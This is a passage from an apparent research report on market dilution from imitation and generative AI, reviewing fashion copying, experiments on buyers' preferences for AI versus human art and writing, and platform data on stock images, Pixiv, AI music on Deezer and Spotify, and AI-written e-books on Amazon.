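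The evidence for the piracy paradox is mostly indirect. Fashion has remained a large industry through decades of copying, but it might have produced more or better designs with legal protection. Raustiala and Sprigman point out that European law protects fashion designs and that companies there behave much as they do in the United States. This suggests that the law matters less than people assume, though it doesn't show that copying helps. The industry's size is also a poor measure of the creative work it supports, since much of the price of a shirt covers cloth and sewing.

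Even if copying increases demand, the extra buying may not be good for everyone else. In a later article, *Faster Fashion*, Raustiala and Sprigman (2021) consider how a faster fashion cycle affects the environment and the people who sew the clothes. They also discuss the possibility that competing for status through clothes is zero-sum, meaning that one person can look more fashionable only if someone else looks less so.

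### Following a trend or copying a dress

Hemphill and Suk (2009), in *The Law, Culture, and Economics of Fashion*, accept that fashion depends on borrowing, but they think Raustiala and Sprigman treat two kinds of borrowing as one. People want to belong to a trend and to express themselves within it. Designers can satisfy both wishes by making their own versions of a popular idea, such as the bohemian skirt. A chain that copies a designer's dress almost exactly adds nothing to this variety and takes customers from that designer.

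Hemphill and Suk argue that close copying hurts small designers most. A famous house can rely on its name, which the law protects. Chanel still charges very high prices for its signature jacket, even though other companies have widely copied it. An unknown young designer has only the design to sell. Hemphill and Suk therefore worry that American law pushes companies toward logos and luxury and away from original design, and they recommend protection against close copies only.

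This objection is strong because the fashion cycle can run on loose imitation. Raustiala and Sprigman themselves note that many so-called copies are new garments that reuse parts of a design. If those are enough to make an old style seem dated, the industry doesn't need exact copies. But Qian found that little-known brands gained the most from fakes of their high-end shoes, which complicates the claim about small designers. The difference may be that the fake shoes carried the original brand's name, while a chain store sells a copied dress under its own.

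Cheap lookalikes have also become fashionable. People recommend these "dupes," short for duplicates, to one another on social media. Unlike counterfeits, dupes don't carry a false label, and they are usually legal. Nobody seems to have produced a sound estimate of how they affect sales of the products they resemble.

The closest evidence concerns fast fashion, cheap clothing that chains bring out very soon after a style appears. In the American Marketing Association's *How Fast Fashion Copycats Hurt and Help High End Fashion Brands* (2024), a researcher explains that copycats help luxury items when the resemblance is modest but take their sales when it is too close. The article advises luxury brands to make their designs hard to copy closely rather than try to eliminate copycats. This fits Hemphill and Suk's distinction quite well.

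Appel, Libai and Muller (2017) argue that the debate has neglected overexposure, in which an item loses its appeal because too many people have something like it. Grossman and Shapiro described a similar effect for status goods. Raustiala and Sprigman argue that this effect helps sell the next design, but it hurts the owner of the current one.

### What carries over to AI

A fake shoe carries the brand's name, so it advertises the brand even while competing with it, whereas an AI-generated picture usually carries no artist's name. This removes the main reason high-end shoes gained from imitation. Low-end shoes lost because many people are happy with something cheap that looks about right, and that still applies to AI pictures. The advantage that little-known brands had might even reverse, because the AI imitations that do carry an artist's name will mostly carry a famous one.

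The difference between cheap and expensive work seems more likely to carry over to generative AI. Someone who sells portraits for $30 should be more vulnerable to a free image generator than someone who sells paintings for $3,000. But the shoe companies sold in all three tiers, so they could shift toward better shoes as the cheap ones failed. Few illustrators who charge $30 also sell $3,000 paintings. The quality gap that protected expensive shoes was also unusually stable, because good shoes required advanced technology, mostly from Italy, and Chinese law granted import licenses only to registered companies, which shut counterfeiters out. Image generators face no similar barrier to improvement.

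The piracy paradox could apply to work that clients buy to look current, such as advertising, album covers and website art. If everyone can produce a certain look in seconds, companies may soon want a different one and pay a person to invent it. The argument is much less convincing for a portrait of someone's cat, which the owner is unlikely to replace because other people have similar ones. Speed also matters, because fashion houses have teams that prepare new collections every season, while an illustrator may need years to develop a style that ChatGPT users can make look dated in a week.

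AI imitations are hard to classify under Hemphill and Suk's distinction between close copying and following a trend. A picture in a general anime style follows a trend, like another bohemian skirt. A picture in the manner of one living illustrator isn't a close copy in their sense, because it reproduces no particular drawing, but it follows one person rather than a trend. OpenAI's 2025 rules drew a similar line between living artists and studios.

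Thingiverse shows that when imitators must credit the original, their imitations can help people discover it. AI companies could in principle adopt a similar rule, but someone who remixes a Thingiverse design knows which file they started with. An image model has learned from a vast number of pictures, so there is usually no single original to link to unless the user names an artist.

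## Experiments on what people prefer and will pay

Sales figures don't show whether someone bought an original because they liked it better than the copy or because they never saw the copy. An experimenter can put both in front of the same person, or show two groups the same picture and tell only one group that a computer made it. This separates taste from price, advertising and luck, which also affect sales.

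### Why people value an original more than a perfect copy

Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, asked why people value an original artwork more than an identical duplicate. In five experiments, they gave people hypothetical stories in which someone duplicated an object. They varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came to exist. Because the two were identical, any difference in value had to come from their history.

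The results supported two explanations, which Newman and Bloom call "performance" and "contagion." Performance means that people value an artwork as the product of a unique creative act, which a copyist does not repeat. Contagion means that people value an object more if the artist physically touched it. If these explanations are right, the bronzes that the Rodin Museum casts today should do well on performance, because Rodin designed them, but badly on contagion, because he never touched them.

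The participants judged imaginary objects, so the experiments show what people think originals are worth rather than what they would pay. Contagion also adds little value to an illustrator's digital files, since nobody has touched them. The illustrator has to rely on performance, which matters only if buyers believe that a person made the picture.

### What an artist's name adds to an AI picture

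In *Generative AI and Artists*, Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023) measured what an artist's style is worth when an AI model supplies it. They started with about 1.5 million different prompts that people had typed into the image generator Stable Diffusion. Almost 46% of the prompts named an artist. Greg Rutkowski, a living fantasy illustrator, was named most often, and Thomas Kinkade was also among the most common names.

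The researchers then made 50,000 pairs of pictures from prompts that differed only in whether they ended with "in the style of" a popular artist. Paid workers chose between the pictures in 5,000 pairs, and a model trained on their choices predicted the rest. The pictures whose prompts named an artist were preferred by a margin of 1.8 percentage points, or roughly 50.9% to 49.1%. This advantage is very small but, with 50,000 pairs, clearly different from zero.

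The effect on what people would pay was larger. Wang and colleagues asked 200 people to imagine shopping for a T-shirt and choose among AI-generated designs priced from $9.99 to $19.99. A style's dollar value can be estimated by comparing how strongly people favored it with how strongly they avoided paying an extra dollar. The style of Alphonse Mucha, the Art Nouveau poster designer, added $7.52 to what the average person would pay, and that of the photographer Ansel Adams added $3.44. The estimate for Frida Kahlo's style was a $2.71 reduction, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

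A second experiment asked 168 people about wall art priced from $14.99 to $49.99. Naming an artist in the prompt added $4.67 on average, but the effect ranged from about −$10 to $20. People valued a picture more when told the artist would receive a percentage of each sale than when told the artist would receive nothing. A flat fee for training the AI on the artist's work had no clear effect. People also valued pictures that used no particular artist's style, perhaps because these raised no question of fairness.

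Participants in both experiments made hypothetical choices, so favoring fair pay cost them nothing. Even so, the results suggest that a seller could recover part of a royalty from customers.

The experiments show that a style has commercial value, but not who loses a sale when someone else uses it. Every T-shirt on offer was AI-generated. Without the Mucha-style shirt, a customer who bought it for $17 might have bought a plainer AI shirt, a museum's licensed Mucha shirt, or nothing. The estimate of $7.52 would be the same in each case, but a licensed seller would lose money only in the second. The customer might also go on to buy a book about Mucha, which the experiment would not record. Wang and colleagues note that AI imitations could make an artist more visible while diluting the value of the artist's name.

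### Readers choose between AI and human imitators

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether AI can imitate particular authors as well as skilled people can. They paid 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programs $75 for each passage of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They gave three AI models the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

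The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate version of the model on each author's work, leaving out the passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which was AI-generated, and no writer judged their own work. The results are given as odds ratios, meaning the odds of readers choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of their choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds ratio is (74 ÷ 26) ÷ (26 ÷ 74), or about 8. The percentages before fine-tuning are this report's conversions from the odds ratios.

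| | Odds ratio before fine-tuning | AI passage chosen | Odds ratio after fine-tuning | AI passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Expert readers, quality of writing | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

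Before fine-tuning, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers already thought the AI passages were better written. Afterwards, both groups preferred the AI passages. The experts' change of mind seems related to clichés, which were common in the AI passages before fine-tuning and put experts off. Pangram, an AI-text detector, identified 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards.

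Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only raw text, which someone would still have to turn into a coherent novel.

The "before" and "after" tests also used different authors and models, so some of the change may not be due to fine-tuning. More importantly, readers were choosing between two imitations, so their preference for the AI's version of Han Kang over a graduate student's doesn't show that they preferred it to Han Kang's own writing. The result most directly threatens people who are paid to write in someone else's style, such as ghostwriters and authors who continue a series after its creator dies.

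*The Creativity of AI* reports an experiment that compared originals with imitations of them. The researchers commissioned charcoal drawings of animals, simple logos and watercolor landscapes, then had Stable Diffusion make pictures based on them. According to *X Intelligence Issue 9* (2025), a publication of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, participants bid real money on their favorites, and the AI pictures they saw were a random selection rather than the best ones. The AI landscapes drew higher bids than the human ones. So an imitation can draw higher bids than the original, at least when the artist is not famous and buyers can compare the two side by side.

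### Can people tell without a label?

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers which of 50 pictures humans had made. Humans had made 24, and the other 26 were AI-generated. People who make AI art had submitted the AI pictures, so these were probably much better than the average AI picture. The median participant got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed answers from the 11,123 people who took the test. Participants said a human had made their favorite picture 76.6% of the time, while other participants said this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap appeared whether or not the favorite was AI-generated. Even among the people who disliked AI art the most, about a third or more chose an AI-generated favorite that they believed a human had made.

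People may have guessed that a human made a picture because they enjoyed it, or they may have enjoyed it more because they thought a human made it. We can't tell which from this test, since participants named their favorites at the end. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. With each extra point on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote the poem. Because the rating came first, the first explanation is more plausible, although people could have suspected who the author was while rating the poem.

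People's preference for human work can benefit AI work that isn't labeled, because the more people like an unlabeled AI work, the more likely they are to think a human made it.

### What buyers pay when they know

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay extra for human work. Many experiments have also found that people rate the same picture or poem lower when they think it is AI-generated. But people who say they prefer human work might still buy the AI version.

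Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment with 654 Americans. Everyone read the first part of the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the readers that AI wrote it and let the other half believe that Brown did. They interrupted the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. They explained that they would draw a price at random and that anyone who had offered at least that much would pay that price, so nobody could gain by giving a false figure.

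People who knew that the story was AI-generated rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But they offered almost as much for the ending as the others did, with a gap of 0.2 cents on an average of about 18 cents. They also offered to do about as much work and spent about as long reading. Even among the 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing, offers did not clearly differ.

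The experiment is good evidence that low ratings don't always lead to low spending. But the sums were tiny, and people made their offers after starting the story, when they presumably wanted to know how it ended. A reader choosing a $15 novel in a bookstore may care more about who wrote it.

Experiments on AI-generated music have had mixed results. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which listeners liked AI-generated songs more than human-made ones. Learning that a song was AI-generated made listeners, mainly pop listeners, less willing to pay for it or listen to it again. An earlier experiment by the same team, using only electronic dance music, found that the label made no difference. Perhaps dance music fans already expect machines to do much of the music-making. The two experiments had 425 and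 1,248 German-speaking participants, according to the team's working paper, *When Music is Made by AI*.

The economists Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker held laboratory auctions of human-made and AI-generated art, using pictures whose origin people could not reliably guess. According to the title of their 2025 paper, they found "consumer indifference between human and AI production." *Valuing AI Art* (2026), written with a fourth colleague, describes the methods of a larger online experiment. Each participant gets £12 to bid on ten prints, or ten mugs with haiku on them, and knows whether they are human-made or AI-generated. The highest bidder in a group of four wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it makes sense for participants to bid what an item is worth to them. The team predicted lower bids for the AI-generated items. Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining?*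 (2026) announced the resulting paper in July without giving its findings.

Even people who strongly prefer human work may buy the AI version if it is much cheaper, as in the earlier example of the $100 portrait commission. Chakrabarty and colleagues make a similar point about disclosure, though their blind test could not examine its effect. Labels also help only when sellers use them, and many AI-generated books have none.

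### Choosing again, choosing among thousands

In almost all of these experiments, participants make one decision about a few works that the researchers picked, whereas real audiences choose repeatedly. A reader who enjoys 450 words of imitation Rushdie may be bored by page 200, or may finish the novel and want more. A buyer may pay an extra $7.52 for a first T-shirt in Mucha's style but nothing extra for a fifth. Repetition could therefore make AI imitations more or less of a threat than a single choice suggests.

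Audiences also have to find works before they can compare them. Suppose a store carries 10,000 thrillers, 500 of them written by humans, and a reader looks at 20 chosen at random. On average, only one of the 20 will be by a human. The reader might choose human thrillers nine times out of ten in a laboratory and still buy an AI-generated one at the store. Real stores don't display books at random, so a reader's chance of seeing a human-written thriller depends largely on how the store ranks and recommends AI-generated work.

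The experiments also provide almost no evidence on how imitations affect sales of the imitated creator's other work. To measure this effect, researchers could show AI pictures in a living illustrator's style to a random half of a group of shoppers, with the illustrator's name on some of the pictures, and then offer everyone the illustrator's own prints at the usual price. If the shoppers who saw the name bought more prints than those who saw no pictures, the imitations would have promoted the original. Qian's laboratory experiments with counterfeit shoes had a similar design, but they recorded what people said they would buy instead of actual purchases.

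## AI images and music on online platforms

Data from real marketplaces also show whether creators respond to AI by uploading more, changing subject or leaving. Economists have studied two image sites where AI pictures arrived suddenly, and music services have begun counting the AI-generated tracks they receive.

### Stock photos

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for advertisements and articles. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same. The artist gets about a third of the price, or roughly $1 per image on a $30 monthly plan for ten images.

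In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and it began doing so six months later. Artists had to label these images and could lose their accounts for lying. Because of copyright concerns, the marketplace did not allow AI-generated "editorial" images, a category that includes pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam therefore used brand names as a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market and used difference-in-differences to compare ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball," with brand names, such as Starbucks or Chanel. Their data covered about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

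Newer estimates appear in the abstract of a talk that Goldberg gave in May 2026, part of the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026):

| Change after AI images arrived | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
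| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

(The 2025 paper estimates changes in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. An article from Stanford's business school, Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, gives increases of 78% in images and 39% in sales, which are the unconverted figures.)

The loss for artists who don't use AI is more certain than the growth in total sales. When Goldberg and Lam tried several other methods in the 2025 paper, sales of non-AI images fell by about 32% to 41%. The growth estimate is weaker because the researchers could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that it sold in the month the artist uploaded it. When they spread the sales over later months instead, the increase in total sales shrank to about 13%.

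### How buyers gain while contributors lose

Suppose artists upload 100 new pictures of tennis balls a month, and buyers license 25 of them at a royalty of $1 each. If AI then changes these numbers by the 2025 percentages, artists upload 219 pictures, 80 of them made without AI. Buyers license 37 pictures, but only 17 of them were made without AI.

Buyers are better off. They license 12 more pictures than before at the same price, presumably because more of them find something close to what they want. Total royalties rise from $25 to $37, but artists who don't use AI earn $17 instead of $25, and the other $20 goes to people who do. AI pictures sell less often, with 20 out of 139 licensed compared with 17 out of 80 non-AI pictures. Someone who can make 100 pictures in an afternoon can make up for slow sales by uploading more, but a photographer who has to hire a model can't.

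Buyers could have gained less than this, because they pay by subscription and some of the extra sales may come from people using up allowances they had already paid for. Goldberg and Lam say their sales data are too limited to show how much consumers gained overall.

They also report gains in quality and variety, but both depend on the measure used. For quality, they trained a model only on pictures from before AI arrived to predict from a picture's content and tags whether it would sell. New pictures then scored about 1% higher in the 2025 paper and 10% higher in the 2026 abstract. Non-AI pictures improved too, which suggests that weaker artists were leaving. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar. But "good" here means resembling pictures that used to sell, and the model was only moderately accurate. Given one picture that had sold and one that hadn't, it ranked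 the sold one higher about 72% of the time. Sales of non-AI images also became concentrated among fewer artists, so some of those who left had probably been selling a fair amount.

The researchers measured variety by how far pictures differed from the average earlier picture for the same search term. The 2025 paper found that this spread grew by about 6% among new pictures but shrank slightly among non-AI pictures. The 2026 abstract is less favorable to AI, describing the AI pictures as heavily concentrated in a narrow range of characteristics, which may limit their value. It also reports that artists who don't use AI have moved into niches.

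Buyers gained most where they had few pictures to choose from. For search terms with fewer pictures than the median, total sales rose by about 63% and sales of non-AI pictures fell by about 23%. For search terms with more pictures, total sales rose by about 35% and non-AI sales fell by about 38%. In a small market, an AI picture of something obscure may not replace an existing picture, because nobody had photographed the subject.

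### How far to trust the comparison

Before AI arrived, about 82% of new pictures in the brand-name markets sold, compared with 24% in the others. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. But photographers may have switched from tennis balls to Starbucks cups once AI arrived, which would inflate the comparison group and exaggerate the loss. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they gave more weight to the brand names least like each ordinary term, which should reduce this problem.

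Uploads of new non-AI pictures fell by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the first AI images, so competition from those images does not explain all of the decline. The prospect of competing with AI may have discouraged some artists ("how can we compete?" one wrote on a forum), and others may have left in protest or to keep their work out of AI training data.

Legal rules seem to have protected uploads of non-AI pictures more than their sales. Anyone who submits a picture containing a human likeness must provide a signed release from the model, which is a problem for AI users because an invented person might resemble a real one. In markets made up mostly of pictures with human likenesses, non-AI uploads fell by about 17%, compared with 23% in other markets. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the rule helps photographers set their work apart. Yet sales of non-AI pictures fell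 by about 30% in both kinds of market.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Stock photographers want to sell their pictures, but many people draw for an audience and earn little or nothing from it. Pixiv, which has more than 100 million registered users, hosts anime- and manga-style art, most of it fan art of characters from franchises such as Pokémon. Anyone can view the art for free, but some creators earn money by selling subscriptions to extra work, taking commissions or selling books elsewhere.

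On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service, NovelAI. It cost as little as $10 a month and was unusually good at anime-style pictures. In November, about 22% of the illustrations posted on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of the comics. Kim and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect on human creators, with comic artists as the comparison group.

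Of about 735,000 incumbent creators followed from April 2021 to March 2023, fewer than 0.5% switched to posting mainly AI-generated work. Almost all AI pictures came from newcomers, who posted about 15 illustrations a month on average, while incumbent illustrators posted between one and two.

After the launch, uploads by incumbent illustrators fell by 10.1% relative to those by comic artists, which had followed a similar trend until then. The most productive 1% of illustrators, who had posted about 12 or more pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helps less experienced people with sketches and details, but they can't show this with their data. This difference by productivity may also explain why earlier studies, which looked at popular creators, found falls of 21% to 38%.

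Creators who regularly linked to commercial sites, such as subscription services and bookshops, have the most to lose. Among them, illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3% relative to comic artists' uploads, compared with 9.4% among other creators. Commercial illustrators' uploads held up slightly better than those of other illustrators, but the gap was wider among commercial creators because commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch, relative to other comic artists. Something unrelated to AI, such as the return of big conventions after the pandemic, may have encouraged comic artists who sell their work to post more.

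### Less attention for each picture

Pixiv users can bookmark a picture to save it to their own collection, and the site records when they do, so Kim and colleagues could measure how much new attention each picture received every month. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the method. This looks like market dilution, measured in attention rather than money.

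Bookmarks fell more in franchises where AI pictures were more common. For each of several dozen franchises, the researchers divided the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted each month by the number of illustrations people had posted each month before the launch. The video game *Genshin Impact* had the highest ratio, and the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* had one of the lowest. Their estimates imply that a franchise with one new AI picture for every two earlier illustrations would lose about 45% more bookmarks per picture than a franchise with none.

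The same comparison for uploads shows a fall of only about 7%, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.075). So there is good evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from human ones in the same franchise, but weaker evidence that this is why illustrators posted less. A franchise can also become more or less fashionable for other reasons, but comparing its illustrations with its comics should account for most of that.

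Some illustrators shifted away from tags that were popular with AI users. Pixiv posts carry tags, such as "black hair" or "school uniform," that help people search. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags were most popular with AI users had chosen the most AI-heavy tags about 20% of the time, and they cut this by about two percentage points. Some of this drop may be chance, since the researchers picked these illustrators because they had used such tags a lot. Other illustrators used the AI-heavy tags slightly more.

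The illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI pictures also drew characters from more franchises, for example *Naruto* as well as Pokémon. The increase was 0.06 franchises a month, or about one extra franchise every 17 months, so most of them changed little.

### What the Pixiv figures leave out

A creator's income can fall by more or less than their uploads. An illustrator might post 10% fewer pictures and earn just as much from loyal subscribers, or post as many as before and lose half their commissions. Combining the results for uploads and bookmarks gives a rough idea of the possible damage. Someone who posts 10% fewer pictures, each of which gets 30% fewer bookmarks, receives about 37% fewer bookmarks in total (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63). If new customers come from new attention, the creator's income could eventually fall much further than their uploads. But many creators also post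 on other sites, where Kim and colleagues couldn't see their activity.

The true effect on illustrators was larger than 10.1% if AI also discouraged comic artists, but smaller if viewers who were tired of AI illustrations turned to comics. The data cover only the first six months after the launch and stop before May 2023, when Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI pictures.

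The AI labels also miss people who used AI for a sketch or a background and finished the picture by hand. Fewer than 0.5% of incumbents posted mainly AI pictures, but many more may have used the tools in some way.

All of this happened with early tools. Comic artists had some protection because these tools didn't reliably keep details consistent from one image to the next. Two NovelAI pictures of a girl playing the guitar, made from the same prompt, might show different buttons and a different guitar.

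Comic artists' protection from AI has probably weakened a lot by 2026. When Google released a new image model in August 2025, it advertised the model's ability to keep a character looking the same across many pictures. Comic artists may still be safer than illustrators, because comics also need a story, pacing and page layouts, and readers follow a series partly to find out what happens next. Nobody seems to have repeated the Pixiv comparison with newer tools. If AI can now draw comics too, a new study would need a different comparison group, because comic artists would no longer show what happens to creators unaffected by AI.

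### AI music: many uploads, few listeners

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated music. It has used its own detection tool since the start of 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Later figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

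| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | more than 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% | 1% to 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | more than 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |

AI tracks first made up more than half of daily uploads on Deezer in July 2026, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). Their share of streams is far smaller, although it has at least doubled since November 2025.

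Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked, typically with bots, to collect royalties. If AI tracks make up 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to AI music is about 0.3% of all streams.

But these figures don't show that people dislike AI music. Deezer leaves the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so few listeners come across them by accident. Its count also covers only fully AI-generated tracks, not songs in which a musician used AI for the drums or the lyrics.

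People also hear more AI music than they realize. Deezer (2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an eight-country Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But people with one such track may still hear little AI music. If just one in every 1,000 saved songs were AI-generated, someone with 800 saved songs would have about a 55% chance of having at least one.

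Surveys suggest that listeners are becoming less curious about AI music. Deezer reports that the share of streaming users who would try fully AI-generated music at least once fell from 66% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest fell between May and November as people moved from positive to negative views, while about a third felt indifferent.

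Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has also excluded profiles it classifies as "AI Personas" from its recommendations by default, though people can still search for them. Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects that this protects a group of producers rather than listeners' taste. The policy does make taste harder to measure, since few people will choose music that Spotify doesn't show them.

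In October, Spotify announced that over the past year it had stopped recommending more than 50 million "AI slop and spam" tracks. It had also removed more than 75 million spam tracks altogether (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). People were uploading spam long before they could generate it with AI, though some headlines described all 75 million tracks as AI-generated slop or spam. Neither number measures how much AI music people listen to.

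### What AI music does to artists' payments

No streaming service seems to have published an estimate of how much AI music has cost human artists, but the listening figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a service divides $1 million equally among 100 million streams, two million of which are of AI tracks. If the service paid for all of them, human artists would lose $20,000, or 2%. If it caught the 85% of AI streams that were fake and refused to pay for them, the AI tracks would earn only about $3,000.

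However many AI tracks are uploaded to a streaming service, they don't reduce human artists' royalties unless people listen to them. Buyers on stock-image sites do choose AI pictures, perhaps because they care less about who made a picture of a tennis ball than about who sings a song. The stock-image marketplace also let customers find AI images through an ordinary search, whereas Deezer stopped recommending AI music.

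The industry expects much larger losses. Deezer cites a forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from a study by the consulting firm PMP Strategy and CISAC, a confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. Many of the organizations that took part in the study, including Deezer, have a stake in the outcome. In the example above, human artists would lose a quarter of their royalties only if AI tracks got a quarter of the streams that the service pays for. On Deezer, AI tracks probably get less than 1%. The losses could come sooner in music that people rarely choose by artist, such as background tracks for advertisements, which streaming figures don't cover.

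## Machine-written books and the legal argument over market dilution

Amazon, which by one estimate sells more than two-thirds of the world's e-books, does less than Deezer to separate human work from AI work. Authors have to tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text, but Amazon doesn't tell shoppers, so a machine-written romance can appear unlabeled next to human-written ones.

Two research teams measured the effects of machine-written books in 2026, and their findings seem at first to conflict. One found that readers were slightly better off and established authors were releasing more books than before. The other found that novels without any AI text were earning less. These findings matter in court because several lawsuits over AI training now depend partly on whether market dilution counts as harm under copyright law.

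### Three times as many new books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that the number of e-books released on Amazon each month tripled between 2022 and late 2025. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI-generated text.

In the May 2026 version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel counted about ten million English-language e-books from 2020 to 2025, then ran the free previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen ones through the AI-text detector Pangram. They classed a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in the first 1,000 words or so. The last column of the table is the number of new e-books multiplied by the share without AI text.

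| | New e-books | Share with AI text | New e-books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

Nearly all of the growth came from books with AI text. It also varied widely by genre. Monthly releases of travel books rose about ninefold between their 2022 and 2025 peaks, while those of literature and fiction rose by about a third.

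Few people read most of the AI books. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used each book's number of ratings as a stand-in for sales. By April 2026 the average AI book had about 6 ratings, compared with about 83 for other books. AI books are newer and have had less time to collect ratings, but they still had about 61% fewer after Reimers and Waldfogel adjusted for age and compared books from the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower, at 4.2 compared with 4.5.

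Ratings are an imperfect measure of sales. In older Amazon data, the correlation between them was about 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months. For the newest books, Reimers and Waldfogel also had to project six years of ratings from a few months of data.

Much of the gap in the number of ratings between AI books and others comes from who uses AI. Among books released from 2023 to 2025, more than 40% by first-time authors contained AI text, compared with about 10% by authors who had published before. Among previously published authors, the less successful ones were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, those with AI text drew about 30% to 35% fewer ratings, a much smaller gap than when they compared books by different authors. The gap between AI books and others also shrank from 2023 to 2025, which they attribute to better technology.

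To test whether established authors were giving up, the paper uses data on every e-book released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, including fantasy, women sleuths, world history and US travel. Authors who had started publishing between 2010 and 2022 released about as many books as expected until mid-2023, and more than expected after that. According to the latest version of the paper, their output of books without AI text stayed stable, so the additional books must contain it.

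On the image sites, by contrast, incumbent illustrators and photographers uploaded less after AI arrived. Perhaps authors had more to gain from the new tools, or a novelist with a half-finished series may be slower to quit than someone who posts drawings. The book study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it counts books rather than the hours or care that went into them.

### Why a flood of books adds little for readers

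Reimers and Waldfogel estimated consumer surplus with a logit model, in which economists infer how much people like each product from how many of them choose it. In its simplest form,

surplus ∝ ln(1 + e^δ₁ + e^δ₂ + e^δ₃ + …)

Each δ is one book's quality, meaning only whatever makes people buy it, and the 1 stands for the choice to buy nothing. For any book, e^δ is the number of copies sold divided by the number of possible purchases that people didn't make.

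Suppose readers have 2,000 occasions on which they might buy a book. A hundred human-written titles sell 10 copies each, and on the other 1,000 occasions people buy nothing. Each title has an e^δ of 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, and the hundred values add up to 1. Now people publish another hundred titles written with AI, each 7% as popular as a human-written one, which is roughly the ratio of 6 ratings to 83.

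| | Sum of e^δ | ln(1 + sum) | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written titles | 1 | 0.693 | |
| Plus 100 AI titles, each 7% as popular | 1.07 | 0.728 | +5% |
| Plus 100 titles as popular as the human ones | 2 | 1.099 | +58% |

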